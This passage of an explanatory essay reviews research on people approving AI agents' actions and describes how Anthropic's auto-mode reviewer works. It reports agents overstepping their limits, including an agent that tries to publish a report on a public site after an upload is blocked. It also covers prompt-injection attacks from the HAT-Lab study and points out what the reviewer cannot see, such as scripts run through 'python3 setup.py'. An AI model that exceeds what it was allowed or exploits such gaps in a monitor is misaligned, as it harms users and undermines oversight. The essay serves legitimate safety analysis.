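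Many Claude Code users have found their own ways to avoid prompts. Anthropic gives these figures for 2026:

- 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 62 per cent of users had at some point turned on bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

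Many of the allow rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 per cent of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43 per cent have one that covers interpreters, which are programs that run code in a language such as Python. Because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, Anthropic considers an interpreter rule essentially equivalent to allowing everything. It is not quite clear whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those who have created a rule. Nearly everyone with a rule has a dangerously broad one in the first case, and about half do in the second.

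Firefox's remembered exceptions were much safer than an allow rule for Python. Each exception covered one certificate on one website, while the Python rule also covers programs written after the user approves it.

Some of the bypass sessions may have run in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, but the company doesn't report how many did. The 62 per cent may also include people who skipped prompts only once. But skipping prompts is common, and Zhong and colleagues explain that users who turn on bypass mode would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session.

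The 97 per cent approval rate covers only the prompts that users saw. It leaves out every command that an allow rule or bypass mode let through, so people reviewed a smaller share of the agents' actions than the figure might suggest.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Many users may well approve commands reflexively, but a high approval rate can't show that they do, although Anthropic argues that a rate of 97 per cent suggests it. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands, only slightly less than the 100 per cent approved by someone who never read them.

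Two users with the same approval rate can also differ in whether they block a harmful command. Suppose each answers 1,000 prompts, one of which is for a harmful command, and refuses 30, giving an approval rate of 97 per cent. The first user refuses 30 harmless commands because they would prefer a different method, and approves the harmful one. The second refuses the harmful command and 29 harmless ones.

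Measuring how well people review commands requires counting how many harmful ones they refuse. Ordinary usage data rarely allows this, because nobody has checked which commands are harmful. An experimenter can solve this by planting a harmful command.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this in a study it published in the August post. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

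Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how many commands only auto mode stopped and how many only the tester stopped. The remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

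| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers approved 86.4 per cent of the commands they should have refused, compared with 11.0 per cent for auto mode. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 of the commands that should have been refused, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone.

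Anthropic also found that testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is the most direct evidence of habituation among people using agents, because it relates the number of earlier prompts to whether the person caught a real danger.

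The drop might still have another cause. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the group that saw the dangerous command late would have had a larger share of careless people from the start. Randomly assigning when each tester saw the command would largely prevent this, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the timing. It also doesn't say how many testers saw the command early and how many saw it late.

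Testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may have formed the habit in earlier work with agents, while others may not have understood the command or cared what it did. Asking for approval less often might therefore prevent the later decline, but users might still approve most dangerous commands.

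### What the testers had at stake

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The numbers could still be right, but ideally an independent team would repeat the study and publish the commands and the instructions given to the testers.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, because the project was artificial and the files at risk were not theirs. Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues in which people saw a certificate warning while logging in to a bank's website. Of the 57 participants, 53 per cent continued past the warning, compared with 36 per cent of those who used their own login details. In a later study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, more than 40 per cent of participants said that the laboratory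 setting had influenced them to continue, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

The 13.6 per cent catch rate may therefore be too low for people working on their own computers. As a rough illustration, if having something at stake reduced the testers' misses in the same proportion as in the bank study, from 53 to 36, they would have caught about 41 per cent of the dangerous commands. That would be three times the measured rate but less than half of auto mode's. Nobody knows whether the same proportion would apply to agents, but the artificial conditions would need to have had a very large effect to explain the whole gap.

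Other features of the study could have made the testers look better than ordinary users. They were professionals, and they knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious. A routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` would presumably be harder to catch.

The comparison between testers and auto mode also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless, so a full comparison would also count the harmless commands each reviewer blocked.

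Finally, the 13.6 per cent figure comes from a group of testers, and a careful person could do better. Anthropic itself wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. But that applies only while the person stays careful, and the drop from 17 to 5 per cent suggests that few people can do so for a whole day.

### What a year of prompts could let through

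A low detection rate matters more to someone who answers many prompts, because there are more chances for a harmful command to get through. A simple formula gives the expected number:

harmful actions approved = prompts × harmful share × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a user answers 50 prompts on each of 250 working days, or 12,500 a year, and one prompt in 2,000 proposes something harmful. The user will then see an average of 6.25 harmful prompts a year. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of harmful prompts, and at that rate the user would approve about 5.4 of them. A reviewer that refused 89 per cent, as auto mode did, would approve about 0.7.

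The figure of one in 2,000 is an assumption and not a measurement. The true share probably varies a great deal with the model, the task and how often the agent reads text from strangers. The result changes in direct proportion to it:

| Assumed harmful share | Harmful prompts a year | Approved at 13.6% detection | Approved at 89% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 62.5 | 54 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6.25 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
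| 1 in 20,000 | 0.625 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In the last two columns, the reviewer with the lower detection rate approves about eight times as many harmful actions as the other reviewer, whatever share of the actions is harmful.

Even an expected 0.7 harmful approvals a year means roughly an even chance of approving at least one harmful action within a year, if harmful prompts arrive independently of one another. The severity depends on the action, but the formula counts a lost scratch file the same as a lost photo library. It also assumes that the detection rates from Anthropic's study apply to the harmful commands this user encounters.

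The formula helps explain why bypass mode can seem reasonable to a habituated user. With no review, all 6.25 harmful actions would run each year, compared with 5.4 if the user clicked through prompts at the testers' rate. Answering 12,500 prompts would therefore prevent fewer than one harmful action a year. A careful user who caught 80 per cent of the harmful prompts would let through only 1.25, so switching to bypass mode would allow five more harmful actions a year.

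An allow rule reduces the number of prompts but not the number of harmful actions the agent proposes. If a rule covers half of the agent's commands, including half of the harmful ones, the user would see half as many prompts, but about 3.1 harmful actions a year would run without review. At the testers' rate, the user would approve another 2.7 from the remaining prompts, for a total of about 5.8, slightly more than without the rule.

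Removing prompts only makes the user safer if the removed prompts are harmless and the user pays closer attention to the rest. If a harness cut the 50 daily prompts to 5 while keeping every harmful one, the user would still see 6.25 harmful prompts a year, but these would make up one prompt in 200. If the user then caught 50 per cent of them instead of 13.6 per cent, they would approve 3.1 harmful actions a year instead of 5.4. The 50 per cent is hypothetical, because Anthropic's study didn't test whether people catch more harmful actions when they see fewer prompts.

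### Code reviewers who approve more over time

The testers worked for a single session, but habits can also develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review code on GitHub, where a human reviewer can approve an agent's proposed change, comment on it or ask for changes. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 proposals from agents.

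The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period, and found that approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews. When they divided each person's reviews into ten stages instead, approvals rose from 27.9 per cent at the first stage to 42.4 per cent at the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Of the reviewers, 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest did not change.

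The reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code. The average fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments. Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best. They argue that if reviewers had simply learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more but continued to inspect the code as closely.

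But the agents' code may have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers who find fewer faults should approve more often and comment less. Better code would therefore explain the drop in comments about as well as less careful reviewing would.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the explanations in several ways, including by comparing the agents' code with code that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of the agents' proposals and 37.8 per cent of the human ones. Approval of agents' code rose to 41.7 per cent by July, while approval of human code fell to 29.1 per cent by June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient towards everybody, but the same thing would happen if only the agents had improved.

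A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence that improving code is not the whole explanation. Experience and date are hard to separate, though, because reviewers gain experience as time passes. The typical proposed change did not get shorter, but a change of the same length can still contain fewer faults.

The median delay between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't show how carefully reviewers read, because the delay includes the time the proposal spent waiting. A reviewer may leave a proposal overnight and then read it for two minutes. A better test would be to plant known faults in the code, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and check whether experienced reviewers miss more of them.

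Code review is also much more deliberate than answering a permission prompt. A reviewer can read the whole change, and the agent isn't waiting for an immediate answer. Even at the last stage, reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' proposals, while Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of their prompts. If attention does decline during code review, it probably holds up no better among people answering prompts in the middle of other work.

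### Asking at better moments

Asking for confirmation less often, and at well-chosen moments, might reduce habituation. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model for choosing when a user should check an agent's work. They first watched eight people use agents. When something went wrong, these people usually noticed it in the final result, looked through the agent's steps for the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest.

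The model calculates which schedule of checks gives the lowest expected total time for a task. Every check takes time, but a longer gap between checks means more steps to search and more work to redo after a mistake. For each possible moment to check, the model calculates how likely a mistake is by then and how long it would take to find and repair, then adds the time for the check itself.

Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. In one of the researchers' tasks, an agent had to fill a shopping cart in 8 steps, each with an 87.5 per cent chance of being correct. Its chance of getting all 8 right was 0.875⁸, or about 34 per cent.

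Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people supervising simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54 per cent), and 39 of the 48 participants (81 per cent) preferred them. These checks cut the time by about 29 per cent when the agent made its mistake early, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late.

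The experiment measured time and preference, not security. Participants preferred a few checks to a single check at the end, so they favored the version that interrupted them more. They never tried confirming every step, which would have been closer to using an agent that asks before each command. The results show that people will accept some interruptions that save them work, but they don't show that seeing fewer prompts would help people catch dangerous commands.

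Participants also had good reason to pay attention, because six of their seven trials contained a mistake. A user of a real agent may answer hundreds of prompts in a row without seeing a harmful one, and habituation develops under those conditions. The checks also came after the agent had acted, which is early enough to remove an item from a shopping cart but too late to stop the agent from deleting a folder or sending an email.

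Time is a poor guide to when an agent should ask about dangerous actions. A model based only on time will seldom schedule a check on a step that goes wrong once in 2,000 attempts, even if the mistake would destroy the only copy of somebody's thesis. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model includes only time. They suggest that later versions should include money and risk, and perhaps require a check for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is. To require such checks, a harness would have to detect high-stakes actions before they ran.

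## What people without a software background approve

Most of the evidence on approval so far comes from programmers and professional testers, and the prompts they saw often showed commands. An agent that handles someone's email, travel and shopping makes requests that are easier to understand. Anyone can understand "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", so difficulty reading the prompt doesn't explain why users would approve that purchase without having asked for it.

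In August 2026, Ting Yan tested how people respond to requests of this kind. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports the results for 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry.

### Seven actions that nobody requested

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks (for example, booking a $35 ride) and 7 were overreach (for example, reading the user's private messages). The session took about 11 minutes.

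Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, which gave the recipient, the amount or the data involved. The participants differed in how they controlled the assistant:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, as a first reviewer. It let 8 actions run and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 overreach actions.
- 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five of the necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

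People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, compared with 53.9 per cent under model review and 39.6 per cent under standing rules. Nearly all the necessary actions ran under each system, so the first two groups did not block more overreach by refusing everything.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when prompted. The percentages in the last column exclude people whose rules had already allowed or blocked the action.

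| Overreach action | Decided on every action | Model review first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
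| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All prompts for overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

About a third of the time, even the most careful group let the agent permanently delete a file that nobody had asked it to touch. A fifth of that group also approved a public post about travelling, from which strangers could learn that the user may be away from home.

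The middle column is discouraging for any system that detects doubtful actions and asks the user about them. Yan had told these participants that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, and the model flagged every overreach action. The participants still approved nearly half of those actions.

### Why the users' own rules protected them least

Standing rules let users decide in advance what an agent may do, and the harness enforces the decision. But 114 of the 140 rules that participants wrote were "Ask me first", which leaves the decision for later. Only 26 rules made the decision in advance, 16 with "Never" and 10 with "Do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "Ask me first" for all four categories.

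The 35 users faced 245 overreach actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "Do it automatically" rules let 15 run. Users saw prompts for the remaining 199 and approved 133. They therefore explicitly approved 90 per cent of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

This explains where the protection failed, but not why the people who wrote rules approved more when prompted than the other groups did. Part of the gap comes from who saw the prompts. Anyone who had forbidden access to private information never saw a request to read messages, so the people who did see it were probably more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain the overall result, which counts everyone. Under standing rules, 60.4 per cent of all overreaching actions ran, compared with 40.3 per cent when people decided on every action.

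The rule-writers don't seem to have hurried, either. They spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, while people who decided on every action took about 8. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

Participants who wrote rules did not always act on their own stated wishes. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone about eight example actions, several of which closely resembled the agent's later overreach. In 56 cases, a participant answered "Never" to the matching example, then wrote an "Ask me first" rule, and later saw the action in a prompt. They approved it in 24 of those cases. People can change their minds for good reasons when they see the details, and "Ask me first" left them free to do so. But someone who wants to keep an agent out of their messages can't count on still wanting that when the agent offers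 to help.

Choosing "Ask me first" was often sensible. A ban on all spending would have stopped the assistant from buying the lounge pass, but also from paying for the ride to the airport. The 16 "Never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions along with the 31 overreach actions. Private information was the exception, because the day's tasks never required it and a ban would not have blocked any necessary action. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "Ask me first" for it and 10 chose "Never". They couldn't have known that the tasks wouldn't require private information when they wrote the rule, since they hadn't seen what the assistant would do.

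Narrower rules might help. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule that allows messages to that person but still asks before messaging strangers. The system could also show users beforehand which actions would need their approval under an "Ask me first" rule. Yan did not test either idea.

A real "Never" rule would also let through some actions it should stop. In the experiment, the researcher had checked each action's category, but a working product has to sort thousands of tools by itself. Yan built a program that does this by giving a model each tool's name and description. When Yan simulated a "Never" rule for each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Yan tested only tools with honest descriptions, not the misleading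 ones an attacker could write.

The rules gave weaker protection and saved little effort. They cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but people also had to spend time writing them. In total, people who wrote rules spent 129 seconds, compared with 142 for people who decided on every action, and this difference could be due to chance. The saving would presumably grow over months of use, because people write the rules only once.

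Participants reported feeling in control under all three systems, with no reliable difference between them. A company that asked its customers the same question would therefore not discover that one of its designs let through 50% more overreach than another. Even an enforced "Ask me first" rule would protect a mailbox like Summer Yue's only if the user said no when the agent asked.

### How far the result holds

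The overreach in this experiment was mild. Many people would be glad to have an assistant confirm their flight, and $12 for travel insurance is a small expense. Yan counted any action that the day's tasks didn't call for as overreach, even if the participant might welcome it, so some approvals were reasonable choices rather than failures of attention.

The airport call is the clearest case, and leaving it out changes the rates but not their order. Without it, people approved 32 per cent of the remaining overreach prompts when they decided on every action, 40 per cent with model review and 61 per cent with their own rules. Reading someone's bank transactions without being asked is also harder to excuse than making a phone call.

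Like the professional testers in Anthropic's study, the participants had nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them more willing to approve actions. But judging the actions was also easier than it would be in everyday use, because the descriptions were clear, there were at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the proposed actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers, who saw commands in a longer session, refused a much smaller share of the dangerous ones. The comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that people outside the software industry are worse at refusing dangerous actions than people inside it.

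Yan at first assigned people to the three systems at random, but then recruited more people only for the standing rules because that group was too small. The later recruits may have differed from the earlier ones, so Yan repeated the analysis with the first wave alone. The disadvantage of standing rules compared with deciding on every action grew slightly, from 20 to 25 percentage points. This supports the direction of the difference, but only 16 people in that wave had written rules.

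Standing rules appear to have done worse than deciding on every action, and probably also worse than model review. The difference from model review is less certain. It was 14.5 points in the full sample, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Yan, who also funded the study. No ethics board reviewed it, because Yan had no access to one. That mainly matters for the participants' protection, but it also means that fewer outsiders looked at the design. In the paper's favour, Yan registered the planned analysis in advance. The plan predicted that the rules would reliably save time and match people's preferences better, and Yan reported that they did neither. Yan had little reason to invent that result, having expected the design to succeed. Someone else still needs to repeat the experiment, preferably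 with participants' own accounts.

### People deceived through a compromised agent

In Yan's experiment, the prompt openly stated what the agent was about to do. But an attacker who has taken over an agent can keep the user from seeing anything alarming. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how often people notice such attacks. They built HAT-Lab, a platform that puts compromised agents in a setting resembling an ordinary workplace, with a working webmail program, PDF résumés and a real software project.

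The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine tasks, without telling them that the study was about security. In one task, the user asks a hiring agent to pick the best candidate, and invisible text in a résumé inflates the applicant's qualifications. In another, an email instructs the user's mail agent to collect personal details from other messages, send them to the attacker and delete the evidence. In a third, a travel agent adds $10 to one company's fares, following an instruction in its booking tool's description. In a fourth, a secretary agent copies a note about recent heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking.

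After each task, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They also compared three warnings:

- A notice at the start of the session. People noticed an attack 8.6 per cent of the time.
- A small reminder next to every reply from the agent. This raised the figure to 20.0 per cent.
- An alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious and stopped the work until the user acknowledged it. This gave the best result, 25.0 per cent.

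Li and colleagues describe the 8.6 per cent as a share of participants. This figure and their overall noticing rate of 14.1 per cent make more sense as shares of completed tasks, because they also count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, as having noticed at least one of the three attacks. Few people understood what they had noticed. Only 2.7 per cent correctly described the attack when they had seen just the opening notice.

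The opening notice failed partly because most people overlooked it; only 24 per cent said they had seen it. The alert was impossible to overlook, but its success depended on how easily users could check the agent's work. In a task about cover letters, where the agent had spelled "University" in German, the share of users who noticed a problem rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent. In the email task, where users would have had to work out what the agent had sent and to whom, it rose only from 9.3 to 15 per cent. These comparisons rest on small numbers. If the 60 people who saw alerts were spread evenly over the tasks, about 20 did each one, so the 15 per cent in the email task was three people.

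The researchers had planted the attacks, so they knew when to show an alert like this. A real product would have to detect suspicious output itself and would sometimes be wrong. Users who saw many false alarms might get used to dismissing alerts, as they do with permission prompts.

People who missed the attack often trusted agents more after the session, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This person took a warning about a possible problem as proof that the system was protecting them.

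The ranking of the three warnings is plausible, but the exact figures may not be reliable. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people each in its method, but lists groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results. It doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear whether people were assigned to the warnings at random.

HAT-Lab also measured whether people noticed something wrong, not what they would approve. Someone might feel uneasy about a reply and use it anyway, or notice nothing and still decline to act on it. Some of the attacks did little harm, and the mail agent deleted its traces, so users had less to notice. The low rates are best read as evidence that people seldom detect a compromised agent from its normal output.

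### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

People also make poor decisions on websites without an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly compared the decisions people make on their own with those they make while supervising an agent. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data or an extra item added to the basket.

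The researchers built 16 websites with one such design each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation. To save time, the researchers showed them recordings of Operator. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and participants could skip a task if they disagreed with what the agent did.

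Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent of the time when supervising Operator. Tang and colleagues' table shows that people did better with Operator in 10 of the 16 tasks, the same in 4 and worse in 2, although they write that people did better in 14. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could shift a result by 9 percentage points.

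| Design | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected setting that shares data | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems necessary | 40.0% | 25.0% |

These five designs gave people supervising Operator the most trouble. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it stopped to ask for confirmation on the same five and avoided the other eleven on its own. People and agent together may therefore have succeeded largely because the agent was fairly careful, and done worst where it left the decision to the person. Even so, people did better on four of these five designs with the agent than they had alone.

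Participants often avoided a trap without recognising it. Many stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They lost nothing by stopping in a study, but someone who needs to book a flight can't always stop as soon as something seems wrong. When Operator asked for confirmation, participants nearly always looked at the request and then agreed.

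People also saw less when they supervised an agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised they were probably too small only after going back to the site.

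Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent did what it did. The screen showed the agent's plan beside its actions, and eight people described switching between the two and missing steps. Following the agent took attention they could have used to read the website.

Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms or find a hidden setting, but they wanted to make decisions about money themselves. One asked for the three best options instead of having the agent choose. That would also make the user look at alternatives, though the researchers did not test whether it reduced mistakes.

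The tasks on these websites were much shorter than a working day with an agent, and 95 per cent of the participants had a university degree. Supervising a live agent is also harder than watching a recording, because it can take a long time and people are tempted to do something else. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues watched YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

### Whether expertise helps

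Direct comparisons give mixed results on whether technical knowledge protects people, though it should help in at least some of these situations. In HAT-Lab, participants with advanced IT or coding skills noticed slightly fewer attacks than everyone else, whichever warning they saw.

| Warning | IT and coding experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every reply | 18.4% | 21.5% |
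| Alert that stops the work | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts judge the quality of an agent's work and then trust the process behind it. In one task, a planted document led the agent to recommend a malicious software package. None of the experts noticed, while 8.1 per cent of the other participants did.

The paradox may not be real. The paper gives no significance test for these differences. A rough calculation for the first row, using the group sizes in the paper's table and treating each task as independent, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from experts doing about 7 points worse to about 2 points better. The software tasks were also meant for people with technical jobs or at least three years of coding experience, so some of the "other participants" in those tasks may have been able programmers. The figures do support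 the conclusion that working in IT gave people no large advantage.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill did help people find silent defects. The two results are compatible because finding a fault in a Python program requires knowing Python, but being a programmer doesn't help someone see that a hiring agent has read invisible text. Knowing how to code is also different from knowing how attackers work, and neither study compared people with and without security training.

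Experience doesn't seem to stop people from approving requests by default. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.5 per cent of respondents had worked in IT for at least six years, yet some still did this. The survey included nobody from outside the profession, so it can't show whether beginners do this more often.

Experts may gain more from what they do before and after the approval prompt. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they keep control of software agents. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result afterwards. A developer who gives an agent a disposable copy of a project risks less by approving a bad command. Home users could take some of the same precautions, but someone has to tell them about these first. The study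 did not measure how much harm these practices prevent.

People can also lose expertise when an agent does the work. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." The researchers connect this to an old concern that people who only supervise a machine lose the practice they need when it fails. A programmer who can judge an agent's commands today may find that harder after two years of approving them.

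### Whether training helps

A search of research preprints found no controlled trial that trained people to supervise an agent and then measured what they approved. One may exist elsewhere, but for now the evidence that training helps is indirect.

Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a flight simulator for security, where people can experience an attack without suffering any damage. Over 90 per cent of the participants who had noticed an attack and had seen reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future. But they said this at the end of a session, and they were the people who had already done best. The researchers didn't bring anyone back to see whether they noticed more attacks the next time. The study's results give some reason to doubt that they would, since participants who said they often double-checked AI output were no better at noticing attacks than those who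 said they seldom did.

Participants who had heard of or experienced problems with AI systems, or were unsure whether they had, noticed attacks in 9.5 per cent of tasks with the opening notice, compared with 5.0 per cent for other participants. In the survey of developers discussed earlier, by contrast, those who knew of an incident involving agents approved actions more readily. Neither study assigned this experience at random, so neither can show what effect that experience has.

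Another possibility is to train people when a risky event occurs. *TrainShield* (2026) describes a browser extension that does this with a short security lesson. Eighteen people, employees of a company and colleagues from a university computer science department, used it for about two weeks and rated it favourably. The test had no comparison group and concerned general computer security, not the supervision of agents.

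Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more silent defects after feedback, though only within a single session. This is the strongest sign that people can improve. An office worker would need feedback about different mistakes, such as a payment the task didn't require or an email sent to a stranger.

A useful trial would randomly assign both office workers and programmers to training or no training, and plant the same harmful requests for everyone. It would also have to retest them weeks later, on their own accounts if that can be done safely. People may remember a lesson well on the day they receive it but still click through prompts after seeing hundreds of them in a month.

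## Letting a model review actions instead of the user

People approve most of the dangerous commands they see, so some companies now ask them less often and have a second model review the agent's actions. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, its version of this for Claude Code, mainly for people who would otherwise turn on bypass mode.

### How an action gets through auto mode

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In auto mode, the harness sorts the agent's actions for a request like this in the following order:

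1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that match the user's narrower allow rules. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the reviewer.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once. A programmer can look through them in git afterwards.
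3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter gives a one-word answer without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt, and an action that it clears runs.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same information again, but this time it reasons before answering. The second answer decides whether the action runs.

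In the example, the agent found the branches and tried to delete them from the shared server. The reviewer would block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The reviewer works from written rules, which in March listed more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as permanently destroying data, sending internal data out, switching off logging or searching for usable credentials. Under these rules, the reviewer should also judge an action by what it would do, however the agent describes it. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should judge the script.

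The second step suits programmers much better than office workers. An agent can overwrite a document in its working folder without review, and someone who doesn't use git may have no earlier version. Overwriting was the most common kind of damage in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected. Anthropic does keep a list of protected files, and edits to those go to the reviewer even inside the project.

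### What the reviewer can and can't see

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. For instance, an agent might claim that the user had already approved a deletion.

The harness also removes the results of tool calls from the reviewer's input, since hostile text usually enters a session through them. For example, a file might contain instructions to send the user's passwords to a web address. The reviewer never reads the file, but it sees a tool call that would send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block the call.

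Anthropic used its test of overreach to compare other sets of inputs for the reviewer. The reviewer did worse when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

Without the tool results, the reviewer lacks some useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. It also can't read a script that came with a downloaded project, because the script's text isn't in any tool call, so the reviewer, like the user, can learn little from the command `python3 setup.py`.

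Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts from the harness rather than the agent. For example, the harness checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

A separate scan looks for prompt injection in web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text. To succeed, an attack has to get past this scan, redirect the agent, and produce an action that the reviewer accepts.

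### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. In one session at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it pauses and permission prompts return. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In March, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action, so the agent can keep looking for other ways to finish the task.

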